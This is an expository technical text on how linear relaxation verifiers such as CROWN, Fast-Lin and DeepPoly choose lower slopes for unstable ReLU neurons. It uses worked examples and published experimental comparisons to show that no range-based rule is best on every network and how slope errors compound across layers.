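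The problem can affect verifiers that subdivide the input region, because cutting off part of a box can move a neuron's midpoint across zero and give the smaller box a worse bound than the original. The verifier can avoid this by keeping the original bound when it is better, since a bound proved for a whole box holds for every part of it. The problem can also affect the binary search for a certified radius, through neurons beyond the first hidden layer. After a failed proof, the search tries only smaller values of ε, so it can miss a larger value at which the proof would have succeeded.

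Computing l and u more precisely can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues take l and u from interval arithmetic because it is fast. Back-substitution would often give narrower ranges, but if it raised a neuron's lower bound from −1 to −0.8 and left the upper bound at 0.9, the rule would switch the neuron to the identity slope. A verifier can narrow the range and still keep the old lower slope, because the lower line is valid whatever l and u are. In this example, keeping the old slope preserves the bound of 0.

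## Why the best slope depends on the rest of the network

Every rule described so far computes an unstable neuron's lower slope from l and u alone. No such rule can give the tightest bound on every network. The proof needs only one unstable neuron and a second path from the input to the output.

### One neuron and a second path

Let the query be a lower bound on

y = ReLU(x) − cx

where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and x ranges from l to u with l < 0 < u. For positive x, y equals (1 − c)x, and for negative x it equals c|x|. Neither is ever negative, and y = 0 at x = 0, so the true minimum is 0 for every c.

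Back-substitution replaces ReLU(x) by αx, which gives y ≥ (α − c)x. A linear expression reaches its minimum at one end of the range:

proven lower bound = the smaller of (α − c)l and (α − c)u

The bound reaches its exact value of 0 only when α = c. If α is greater than c, the bound is too low by (α − c)|l|, and if α is less than c, it is too low by (c − α)u.

c is a weight elsewhere in the network, and changing it does not affect l or u. A rule based only on l and u therefore picks the same α for every c, and that α is exact for only one value of c. For every other value, setting α = c gives a strictly better bound.

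The following table gives the proven bounds for three values of c when x ranges from −1 to 1. On this range the parallel slope is ½, and each of the three fixed slopes gives an exact bound for one query.

| Query | Zero slope | Parallel slope | Identity slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x), c = 0 | 0 | −½ | −1 |
| ReLU(x) − ½x, c = ½ | −½ | 0 | −½ |
| ReLU(x) − x, c = 1 | −1 | −½ | 0 |

The best slope is 0 when c is negative and 1 when c is above 1. In both cases, it gives the exact minimum.

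An ordinary layered network has no direct path from input to output, but a stable neuron can supply the term −cx. If a second hidden neuron has pre-activation x + 1, which lies between 0 and 2 when x lies between −1 and 1, it is stable and outputs exactly x + 1. With an output weight of 1 on the unstable neuron, −c on the stable one and a bias of c, the network computes ReLU(x) − c(x + 1) + c = ReLU(x) − cx.

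Tilting a lower line about the origin tightens it on one side and loosens it on the other, so the effect on the bound depends on where the query reaches its minimum. But *Fastened CROWN* (2019), which searches for bounding lines by gradient methods, proves that raising a lower line without tilting it never loosens the bound, whatever the other lines are.

The same family of queries also shows what the parallel slope and the minimum-area rule are good for. If c can be anything from 0 to 1, the bound can be too low by as much as the greater of α|l|, when c = 0, and (1 − α)u, when c = 1. This is the largest vertical error from before, so the parallel slope has the best worst case. If c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average shortfall is

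½(α|l| + (1 − α)u)

This is proportional to the area between the upper and lower lines, so the minimum-area rule gives the smallest average shortfall. But if c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is ½α²|l| + ½(1 − α)²u, which is smallest at the parallel slope. So the slope that is best on average depends on which weights are likely in the rest of the network.

### Neurons with identical ranges

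In the one-neuron family, a rule could still happen to pick the right slope for a particular c. With two neurons, a range-based rule can be certain to fail. Consider

y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − x₂

with both inputs between −1 and 1. An ordinary network can compute this with three hidden neurons, whose pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and x₂ + 1. The last neuron is stable. The output weights are 1, 1 and −1, and the added constant is 1.

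The true minimum is 0, because neither ReLU(x₁) nor ReLU(x₂) − x₂ can be negative. Replacing the two unstable ReLUs by their lower lines gives

y ≥ α₁x₁ + (α₂ − 1)x₂

The minimum of the right-hand side is −α₁ − (1 − α₂), or α₂ − α₁ − 1. If both neurons have the same slope, the slopes cancel and the bound is −1. The zero, parallel and identity slopes all give this bound, and so does IBP. But with α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, back-substitution proves the exact bound of 0.

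Both unstable neurons range from −1 to 1, so any rule based only on l and u gives them the same slope, which yields a lower bound of only −1. If a larger network sums k copies of this one, each with its own inputs, the true minimum is still 0, but every such rule gives a lower bound of only −k.

Under the minimum-area rule, small changes to the ranges can make the two slopes differ, but the larger slope may go to the wrong input. If x₁ ranges from −1 to 0.99 and x₂ from −0.99 to 1, the rule sets α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, which gives the exact bound. Swapping the two ranges gives α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and the bound falls to −1.98. The parallel slope gives a bound of about −0.995 in both cases.

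The same problem arises with other activation functions. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies S-shaped activations, for which a verifier must choose both the upper and the lower line. Its example network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, and the property holds if the difference between two outputs is always positive. Lines chosen to minimise the area between them give bounds of −0.079 and 6.073 on this difference, so the proof fails. Tangents at the two ends of the pre-activation range lie much farther from the activation function, but they give bounds of 0.177 and 5.817, so the proof succeeds.

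Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish neuron-wise tightness, which measures how closely two lines fit one activation function, from network-wise tightness, which measures the resulting bounds on the output. They compared three verifiers with different neuron-wise rules on 20 networks. VeriNet gave the largest average certified radius on 13 of them and DeepCert on the other seven, and the two differed by less than 3%. This supports the claim that no neuron-wise rule is best for every network, although the small differences suggest that the choice between these two rules mattered little on the networks tested.

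Some restrictions on the weights make a neuron-wise rule optimal. Zhang, Wu and colleagues prove this for their own rule on networks whose weights are all non-negative. For such ReLU networks, the zero slope gives the exact lower bound on any single output. When no weight is negative, increasing an input never decreases a pre-activation, so all pre-activations reach their minimum at the same corner of the input box. At that corner, each unstable neuron has z = l, where the zero-slope line equals the ReLU. The guarantee does not extend to the difference between two class scores, because subtracting one score introduces negative coefficients.

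### The bound as a function of the slopes

In a network with one hidden layer, l and u come directly from the input box and do not depend on the slopes. For any fixed input x, the lower bound that back-substitution gives is then a linear function of the slopes:

(sum of wⱼαⱼzⱼ over unstable neurons with positive wⱼ) + (terms without slopes)

The proven bound is the minimum of this expression over the box. As a minimum of linear functions, the bound is concave in the slopes, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. It is also piecewise linear in the slopes, because the minimum over a box always occurs at one of its finitely many corners. Concavity makes the best slopes easier to find, because a choice that no small change can improve is the best overall.

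The formula for the minimum over a box subtracts ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), where aᵢ is the final coefficient of input xᵢ and depends linearly on the slopes. The linear pieces meet where a coefficient is 0, because its absolute value bends there. A slope strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be the unique best choice if it makes an input's coefficient 0. In the query ReLU(x) − cx, the coefficient of x is α − c, which is 0 when α = c.

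An interior optimum does not require a stable neuron. Let

y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The second ReLU has a negative coefficient, so the verifier uses its upper line, ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1. This gives

y ≥ (α − ½)x₁ − ½x₂ − 1

The minimum is −1.5 − |α − ½|. A slope of ½ gives a lower bound of −1.5, whereas slopes of 0 and 1 both give only −2. The term −½x₁ comes from the relaxation of another unstable neuron, so the best slope depends on that neuron's range as well as on the network's weights. The true minimum is −1, and the remaining gap of 0.5 comes from the upper line.

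There is always an optimal choice with at most n slopes strictly between 0 and 1, where n is the number of inputs. The boundaries at 0 and 1, together with the conditions aᵢ = 0, divide the space of possible slopes into regions on which the bound is linear. On each region, the bound reaches its maximum at a vertex, where at least as many independent conditions hold as there are slopes. At most n of these can have the form aᵢ = 0, so the others must fix slopes at 0 or 1. When a network has many more neurons than inputs, most of the best slopes can therefore be 0 or 1.

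For example, if a query on an MNIST network with 784 inputs depends on the lower slopes of 5,000 unstable neurons, at least 4,216 of those slopes can be 0 or 1. The minimum-area rule can still be far from optimal, because for any of these neurons it can choose 0 when 1 is better, or 1 when 0 is better.

The best slopes in a one-hidden-layer network also give the same bound as the triangle relaxation. At a fixed input, the value of α that maximises αz is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative, and the maximum is ReLU(z). The verifier has to use the same α for the whole box, but this doesn't loosen the bound. The query is linear in the slopes for a fixed input and linear in the input for fixed slopes, so by the minimax theorem, maximising over the slopes and minimising over the inputs gives the same result in either order.

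The best provable bound is therefore the minimum of the query when each unstable ReLU with a negative coefficient is replaced by its upper line and those with positive coefficients are kept exact. If no unstable ReLU has a negative coefficient, this is the true minimum. This is why the right slopes prove the exact bound in both ReLU(x) − cx and the two-neuron example.

With more hidden layers, slopes multiply one another and also affect l and u in later layers, so the bound need not be concave in all the slopes jointly. *DualApp* (2022) also describes finding the network-wise tightest lines as a non-convex problem that takes a lot of computation to solve.

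### Queries that need opposite slopes

The best slope can differ between queries on the same network. Suppose a classifier has three classes and an input x between −1 and 1. The correct class's score exceeds the two rival scores by

F₁ = ReLU(x) + 0.4 and F₂ = ReLU(x) − x + 0.4

Both margins, F₁ and F₂, are at least 0.4, so the classification never changes. With a lower-bound slope of α, back-substitution gives the bounds F₁ ≥ 0.4 − α and F₂ ≥ α − 0.6. The first bound is positive only if α < 0.4 and the second only if α > 0.6, so no single slope proves that both margins are positive.

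Using the zero slope for F₁ and the identity slope for F₂ proves the exact margin of 0.4 for both. On a general range from l to u, a shared slope α makes the bound on F₁ too low by α|l| and the bound on F₂ too low by (1 − α)u. At least one of these gaps is always positive.

Conflicts can also arise between hidden neurons, because each pre-activation in the next layer needs its own lower and upper bounds. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore produces up to 2,000 queries on the layer before it. If that layer has 1,000 unstable neurons, using separate slopes for each query requires up to 2 million slopes, while sharing them across queries requires only 1,000.

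In a network with one hidden layer, the lower and upper bounds on the same expression never need different lower slopes for a neuron, because under the sign rule only one of the bounds uses that neuron's lower line. In a deeper network, the two bounds use different lines in the later layers, so an early neuron's coefficient can be positive for the lower bound and negative for the upper bound. Both bounds then use the neuron's lower line, but the best slope may differ between them. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) keeps separate slopes for lower and upper bounds for this reason.

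### Rewriting the network

The best slope also depends on how a network computes a function. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, compare always using the zero slope with always using the identity slope. Their comparison relies on the equation

ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x)

Both sides equal x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative. A network can use the right-hand side in place of any ReLU if it can carry the extra x forward, for example through a stable neuron or a skip connection (which passes a value around one or more layers).

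If the verifier uses a lower slope of α for the new neuron, ReLU(−x), its lower line is −αx. Adding x gives (1 − α)x, which is the original neuron's lower line with slope 1 − α. The identity slope on the new neuron therefore has the same effect as the zero slope on the original, and vice versa. Baader and colleagues show that the upper line does not change.

Rewriting every ReLU in a network therefore swaps the bounds that the zero and identity slopes give. Neither slope can be better in general, because for every network on which the zero slope gives the tighter bound, there is another network computing the same function on which the identity slope's bound is tighter by the same amount.

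The parallel slope gives the same bound before and after rewriting. The new neuron's range is −u to −l, so its parallel slope is |l|/(u + |l|), which is 1 minus the old slope. The minimum-area rule also gives the same bound, except possibly when u = |l|, because swapping u and |l| switches its slope between 0 and 1.

The following example shows these effects. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the interval between −1 and 1, so f is 0 on this interval and rises at rate 1 as x moves away from it in either direction. Four networks compute f, and the table gives the lower bound proven for each when x is between −2 and 2. The true minimum is 0.

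| Network | Zero | Identity | Parallel | Minimum-area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | −2 | −½ | 0 |
| −x − 1 + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) | −3 | −3 | −½ | 0 |
| x − 1 + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) | −3 | −3 | −½ | 0 |
| −2 + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x) | −2 | 0 | −½ | 0 |

Rewriting both ReLUs turns the first network into the last and swaps the results of the zero and identity slopes. The minimum-area rule is exact for all four networks on this range, but not on every range. For x between −3 and 0.5, it gives a lower bound of only −1.5 for each network, while the zero slope still gives 0 for the first.

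Baader and colleagues ask which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation can analyse exactly, meaning that the proven minimum and maximum equal the true ones on every input box. For functions of one variable made of straight segments, IBP can do this for all monotone functions but not for all convex ones. It fails on |x|, for example. The zero and identity slopes each work for all monotone and all convex functions of this kind. Because rewriting exchanges the two analyses, both slopes can express exactly the same functions.

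For a convex function, Baader and colleagues use networks of the form

b + cx + γ₁ReLU(±(x − x₁)) + … + γₖReLU(±(x − xₖ))

where x₁, …, xₖ are the points at which the slope changes and each γᵢ is the size of the change. Either sign is possible at each point if b and c are adjusted to match, which gives 2ᵏ networks. The table above lists all four for a function with two such points.

The zero slope gives exact results only when every ReLU switches on as x moves away from the function's minimum. Baader and colleagues prove this by considering a small interval around one point xᵢ, where only the ReLU that switches at xᵢ is unstable. The zero slope removes this ReLU from the lower bound, so the bound takes the straight segment from the side where the ReLU is off and extends it across xᵢ. If that segment slopes downward as it crosses, the bound falls below the function, so the ReLU must be off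 on the side nearer the minimum.

A function with a flat lowest segment, such as f, needs one ReLU at each point where its slope changes. If the function instead has a single lowest point, it rises on both sides, so one ReLU there cannot satisfy the condition in both directions, and the exact network uses two, one for each side. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, and zero slopes give a lower bound of 0, its exact minimum. The network 2ReLU(x) − x computes the same function with one ReLU, but on the range from −1 to 1 both the zero and identity slopes give a lower bound of only −1.

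The original query ReLU(x) − cx has a similar solution. It equals

(1 − c)ReLU(x) + cReLU(−x)

For c between 0 and 1, both coefficients are non-negative, and zero slopes give the exact bound of 0. The slopes no longer need to depend on c because the network's structure now encodes it.

The triangle relaxation is exact for all 2ᵏ sign choices. Its lower boundary is the ReLU, so adding the lower boundaries with positive weights reproduces the convex function. Optimised slopes give the same lower bounds on these networks because they have one hidden layer and every ReLU has a positive coefficient.

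These results are about whether a suitable network exists. A verifier is normally given an already trained network, whose ReLUs may not be arranged as a fixed slope requires. So the equal expressive power of the zero and identity slopes does not predict which will give tighter bounds on a particular trained network.

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot always be exact. For example, the larger of x₁ and x₂ equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs range from 0 to 1, any lower slope between 0 and 1 gives the correct minimum of 0, but the upper line gives ½(x₁ + x₂ + 1), whose maximum is 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function gives exact bounds on every box under the triangle relaxation. No choice of lower slopes can improve on that relaxation, so no combination of network and slopes can give exact bounds on every box.

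Relaxing several ReLUs together can overcome this limit. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that jointly relaxing all the neurons in a layer can give exact bounds if the network is first rewritten in a suitable form. Without this rewriting, even joint relaxation of a whole layer is inexact on some networks.

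## How slope choices compound with depth

In a network with several hidden layers, the slopes chosen in one layer affect the bounds l and u that the verifier proves for the next. These bounds determine which later neurons count as unstable, how large their relaxations are, and which slopes they get under a rule based on l and u.

### One ReLU inside another

Let

y = ReLU(ReLU(x))

with x between −1 and 2. The outer ReLU is redundant, because the inner one never outputs a negative number. So y equals ReLU(x) and lies between 0 and 2.

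To bound the outer ReLU, the verifier needs bounds l and u on its input, which is the inner ReLU's output. The inner upper line, ⅔(x + 1), gives u = 2 for any lower slope. A zero lower slope at the inner ReLU gives l = 0, so the outer ReLU is stable and needs no relaxation. With the identity slope, the inner lower line is x, which gives l = −1, so the verifier treats the outer ReLU as unstable even though its actual input is never negative.

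The unnecessary relaxation loosens the bounds on both sides. If the outer neuron also gets the identity slope, the lower bound on y is x, whose minimum is −1. Substituting the inner upper line into the outer one gives an upper bound of (4x + 10)/9. This bound and the inner upper line both equal 2 at x = 2, but at x = −1 the bound is ⅔ while the inner line is 0. The looser upper bound matters in a query such as y − x, whose true maximum is 1.

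The following table applies each rule to both neurons.

| Method | Range of the outer ReLU's input | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero slope | 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| identity slope | −1 to 2 | −1 | 5/3 |
| parallel slope | −2/3 to 2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| minimum-area rule | −1 to 2 | −1 | 5/3 |
| IBP | 0 to 2 | 0 | 3 |
| true value | 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 |

IBP gives the exact range of y but a poor bound on y − x, because it ignores that both terms depend on x. Switching only the outer neuron to the zero slope would restore the lower bound of 0 on y but not improve the bound of 5/3 on y − x, which comes from the upper lines.

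The slope chosen at one ReLU can also change which slope a rule selects at a later one. Suppose the outer ReLU's input is ReLU(x) − 0.8, which lies between −0.8 and 1.2. With the zero slope at the inner ReLU, the computed bounds match this range exactly, and the minimum-area rule selects the identity slope for the outer ReLU. With the identity slope at the inner ReLU, the computed range widens to −1.8 to 1.2, and the rule selects the zero slope for the outer ReLU. The wider range also increases the area of the outer ReLU's triangle relaxation from 0.48 to 1.08.

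### Growth over many layers

Wang and colleagues state that the output error is exponential in the error introduced at each neuron, and conclude that tighter bounds on early neurons greatly reduce the output error. How fast the error grows depends on the slopes.

Consider a chain with one neuron per layer. The first pre-activation is x, between −0.5 and 1, and each later one is 1.5 times the previous neuron's output minus 0.5. Every output lies between 0 and 1, so every pre-activation lies between −0.5 and 1. All the methods find the correct upper limit of 1 in every layer, but their lower limits differ:

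| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero slope or IBP | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| identity slope | −0.5 | −1.25 | −2.38 | −4.06 | −6.59 | −56.7 |
| parallel slope | −0.5 | −1 | −1.25 | −1.33 | −1.36 | −1.37 |
| minimum-area rule | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.5 | −1.25 |

With the identity slope, the lower limit in layer k is 1 − 1.5ᵏ, so the error grows exponentially. The parallel slope gets smaller as |l| grows, and the lower limit levels off near −1.37. The minimum-area rule switches to the zero slope whenever |l| exceeds u, which removes the accumulated error.

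Negative weights make this switch less effective, because a loose lower limit at one neuron then raises the upper limit at the next. Suppose each later pre-activation is instead 1 minus 1.5 times the previous output. IBP still gives [−0.5, 1] in every layer. Under the minimum-area rule, the first four layers all use the identity slope, and the range widens to [−4.16, 3.44] by the fifth, which is the first layer where |l| exceeds u.

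### Which slopes can give looser bounds than IBP

A zero slope guarantees bounds at least as tight as IBP's at every depth. Both methods start from the same ranges in the first layer. If the verifier's ranges for one layer lie within IBP's, each unstable neuron's output stays between 0 and u, as in IBP, so adding up the worst cases gives ranges for the next layer that also lie within IBP's. Back-substitution gives ranges at least as tight, because it lets terms cancel.

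With any nonzero slope α, the lower line falls to αl while IBP's interval starts at 0, so each unstable neuron's lower bound can be looser than IBP's by up to α|l|. This applies to the identity and parallel slopes, and to the minimum-area rule wherever it picks the identity slope. Cancellation can offset these losses but is not guaranteed to.

Baader and colleagues use nested ReLUs to build monotone functions that IBP can analyse exactly. An example is

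1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

which clips x to the range from 0 to 1. For x between −1 and 2, IBP and the zero slope both prove the exact output range, 0 to 1. The identity slope proves only −1 to 2, which is the range of x itself. Baader and colleagues accordingly carry their construction over to the zero slope unchanged, but have to modify the network for the identity slope.

Zero slopes give bounds at least as tight as IBP, but these bounds are not always exact. In a worked example in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022), zero slopes improve on IBP and give optimal bounds for two neurons in the second layer, but not for a third.

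There is also a limit to how loose the other slopes can be. Since αl is never below l, any rule based on a neuron's range gives bounds at least as tight as those from an interval analysis that lets each unstable ReLU output anything from l to u. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) proves a related result, that CROWN's bounds converge as the input region shrinks because they always lie inside those of an interval method that converges. This holds even though CROWN is not inclusion isotonic, meaning that a smaller input region can get looser bounds, as the minimum-area rule's jump at u = |l| showed.

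### Keeping the better bound at each neuron

The usual fix is to compute both linear and interval bounds for every pre-activation and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, uses this step in an algorithm called IBP-Lin, so adding linear bounds can never loosen a range. IBP-Lin computes each layer's interval bounds from the previous layer's tightened ranges, so they can also be tighter than those of plain IBP.

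*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* describes a tool, Luna, that keeps the IBP bounds of any neuron IBP proves stable and runs CROWN only for the rest. While optimising slopes, Luna never lets a hidden neuron's range become wider than the tightest one found so far. Otherwise, a looser range could make more neurons unstable, and the extra relaxations would loosen later ranges.

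In the nested example with identity slopes, the repair replaces the outer neuron's lower limit of −1 with IBP's 0. The outer neuron becomes stable again, and the upper bound on y − x returns to 1. But the repair does not change the inner neuron's lower line, so back-substitution still gives a lower bound of −1 on y.

If the query is y alone, the verifier can use IBP's bound of 0 instead. But when y is one term of a larger query, the substituted x remains in the expression, and IBP may be too loose for the query as a whole. For example, IBP and all the fixed slopes gave −1 for the earlier query ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − x₂, so taking the better bound does not help.

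The repair can loosen a linear bound when combined with the minimum-area rule. Take ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.8), again with the identity slope at the inner ReLU. Without the repair, the outer neuron's range is −1.8 to 1.2, so the rule gives the zero slope, which proves the exact lower bound of 0. The repair narrows the range to −0.8 to 1.2, so the rule selects the identity slope instead, and back-substitution gives a lower bound of −1.8.

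### Networks trained with interval bounds

IBP training fits a network's weights using a loss computed from IBP bounds. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, by Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), investigates why CROWN often gives very loose bounds on the resulting networks. It credits this observation to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP. This hybrid uses IBP to find the ranges of the hidden neurons and back-substitution only for the final output.

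Lyu and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the lines:

- The constant strategy uses horizontal lines at ReLU(l) and ReLU(u) for every neuron, including stable ones.
- The tight strategy uses exact lines for stable neurons and the zero slope, with the usual upper line, for unstable ones.
- The adaptive strategy differs from the tight strategy only at unstable neurons, where it follows the minimum-area rule.

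The tight strategy is tighter than the constant one, but not necessarily the tightest available.

Linear bound propagation (LBP) is a variant of CROWN that needs less computation. It stores linear bounds on each pre-activation in terms of the inputs, so it substitutes back only one layer at a time. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, while CROWN's grows with the square of that number. CROWN-LBP uses LBP to bound the hidden layers and full back-substitution to bound the output.

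*Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* proves that, under the tight strategy, CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP, which is at least as tight as both LBP and CROWN-IBP, and that these two are at least as tight as IBP. The theorem does not rank LBP against CROWN-IBP. Constant lines contain no z, so back-substitution with them stops after one layer and gives the same bounds as IBP. The tight strategy's lines are never looser than the constant ones, and tighter lines give tighter bounds under a certain condition.

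The condition is that back-substitution with the looser lines must itself give hidden ranges at least as narrow as the l and u in use. The repaired nested example shows why this matters. On the stored range of 0 to 2, the outer line z is tighter than the constant 0. But the inner identity line lets z fall to −1, so the outer line z gives a worse bound than the constant 0.

The main test used a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP for pixel changes of up to 8.8/255 and verified at 8/255. Lyu and colleagues did not run full CROWN on it because CROWN exceeded the 12 GB of GPU memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. The table below gives the verified error (the percentage of images not proven to be classified correctly) and the mean lower bound on the margins between the correct class and the others.

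| Method | Error, minimum-area | Error, zero slope | Mean bound, minimum-area | Mean bound, zero slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 70.10% | 2.1252 | 2.1252 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% | −12.016 | 2.1520 |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% | −245,860 | 2.1278 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | 69.98% | −151,630 | 2.1521 |

The paper reports a sample of 100 test images, which cannot produce an error of 70.10%, so the percentages probably come from a larger set.

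CROWN-IBP and CROWN-LBP bound the output in the same way and differ only in how they compute the hidden ranges. With the minimum-area rule, switching from IBP's hidden ranges to LBP's lowers the mean bound from about −12 to about −152,000. Most of the looseness therefore comes from ranges that widen from layer to layer. The rule still raises the error by more than 15 percentage points with IBP's hidden ranges, so tightening the ranges alone would not be enough on this network.

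On normally trained networks, the minimum-area rule usually gives tighter bounds than the zero slope. Lyu and colleagues found this on an MNIST network, where they could also run full CROWN, and on a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture as the IBP-trained one. On the CIFAR-10 network, LBP and CROWN-LBP gave bounds one to three orders of magnitude tighter than IBP and CROWN-IBP.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training loss. IBP training adjusts the weights so that constant lines give good bounds, and for an unstable neuron the constant lower line is the zero-slope line. The loss does nothing to keep bounds tight when the lower line is z. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not rule out other differences between the networks as the cause.

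A useful test would be to verify networks whose training loss used the minimum-area rule. Lyu and colleagues used that rule in the loss throughout their CROWN-IBP training on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2.2/255. However, they verified the resulting networks only with IBP and the tight strategy, so we can't tell from their results whether training with a rule makes it the better choice for verification.

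There is more direct evidence on why the tight strategy improves so little on IBP. Most neurons in the IBP-trained networks are always inactive, whereas more than 95% are unstable in a normally trained one. Every strategy uses the line 0 for an inactive neuron, so the choice of strategy makes no difference there. On two smaller IBP-trained MNIST networks, CROWN-LBP with zero slopes lowered the verified error only from 15.85% to 15.84% and from 18.25% to 18.22%.

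To check this explanation, they replaced the ReLUs in the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network with leaky ReLUs and kept the weights. Inactive neurons then have a sloping output, which linear bounds, unlike constant lines, can follow. The gap between the methods widened as the leak increased, and LBP was much tighter than IBP at a leak of 0.01. In a network trained with that leak from the start and verified at 2/255, CROWN-LBP lowered the error from 52.02% to 47.26%. These results support the explanation for the small gains over IBP, but they do not address why the minimum-area rule does so badly on the remaining unstable neurons.

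## Measured differences between fixed rules

In experiments on trained networks, the minimum-area rule mostly outperforms the parallel slope. Its certified radius is about 8% to 28% larger, depending mainly on the network. The advantage shrinks or disappears on some networks whose training loss included proven bounds.

### CROWN against Fast-Lin

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN, which used the minimum-area rule, with Fast-Lin, which uses parallel slopes. They reused Weng and colleagues' trained fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 100 random test images, and randomly chosen rival classes. They skipped misclassified images. Each certified radius is for a single rival class.

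CROWN and Fast-Lin differ mathematically only in the lower slope, because CROWN with parallel slopes is Fast-Lin. However, each method computes its own hidden ranges, so the results include the indirect effect of the slopes on l and u in later layers.

The following table gives the average certified radii in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The last column gives the average size of the smallest perturbation an attack found that made the network choose the rival class.

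| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 8.2% | 1.878 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.439 | 0.508 | 15.8% | 2.039 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 20.8% | 1.892 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0765 | 0.0953 | 24.5% | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0413 | 0.0525 | 27.0% | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26.3% | 0.973 |

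The gain grows with depth on the three MNIST networks, which all have the same width. This is consistent with slopes compounding from layer to layer, but there is only one network at each depth. The CIFAR-10 networks are weaker evidence about depth because their widths differ. On those networks, the gain falls slightly between six and seven layers.

The choice of norm matters much less. On the four-layer MNIST network, the gain is 21.1% when the limit applies to each pixel separately (the ℓ∞ norm) and 19.4% when it applies to the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it is about 26% in all three norms.

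Zhang and colleagues state a maximum gain of 26% in the main text and 28% in the appendix. The main text's table covers only the four-layer MNIST network and the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, with random rival classes. The appendix adds the other four networks and also uses the runner-up class (the one with the second-highest predicted probability) and the least likely class as rivals. The 28% gain comes from the six-layer network with the least likely class as the rival, where the ℓ2 radius rises from 0.0439 to 0.0562.

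On the same network, the gain is 24.6% against the runner-up and 27.0% against a random class. The gains follow the same order in the ℓ2 norm on the other three of the four deepest networks. Less likely classes also have larger certified radii, so the minimum-area rule's advantage may grow with the size of the perturbation. But changing the rival class also changes the query, so these figures do not isolate the effect of perturbation size.

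Even the larger gains are small compared with the remaining uncertainty. On the four-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lin's average radius is 10% of the attack's and CROWN's is 12%, so changing the slope closes only about 2% of the gap between Fast-Lin's radius and the attack's. The rest may come from the upper lines, from the limits of relaxing each neuron separately, or from smaller successful perturbations that the attack missed.

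The tables also give only averages. They do not reveal on how many images the parallel slope gave the larger radius.

### DeepPoly against DeepZ

DeepPoly and DeepZ differ in representation as well as slope, because DeepZ uses zonotopes. However, Singh and colleagues note that DeepZ and Fast-Lin have the same precision on fully connected ReLU networks.

A zonotope reproduces the sign rule when the lower and upper lines are parallel. Suppose an unstable neuron's output in the zonotope is αz + ½h + ½he, where e is a noise variable, and this output has coefficient w in a lower-bound query. If w is positive, the worst case is e = −1, which gives wαz, the lower line's contribution. If w is negative, the worst case is e = 1, which gives wαz + wh, the upper line's contribution. Back-substitution with parallel slopes uses the same expressions.

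On fully connected ReLU networks, the difference in bounds between DeepPoly and DeepZ comes from the slopes, apart from small effects of how each program guards against rounding errors.

Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images of each dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. They then counted how many of these they could verify when every pixel may change by up to ε, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

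| Fully connected network | Hidden layers | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, medium | 9 | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, large | 4 | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 6 | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 9 | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 7 | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

DeepPoly leads by 20 to 23 percentage points on all five networks. These gaps are weak evidence about the effect of depth, because a count depends on how many images lie close to the chosen ε.

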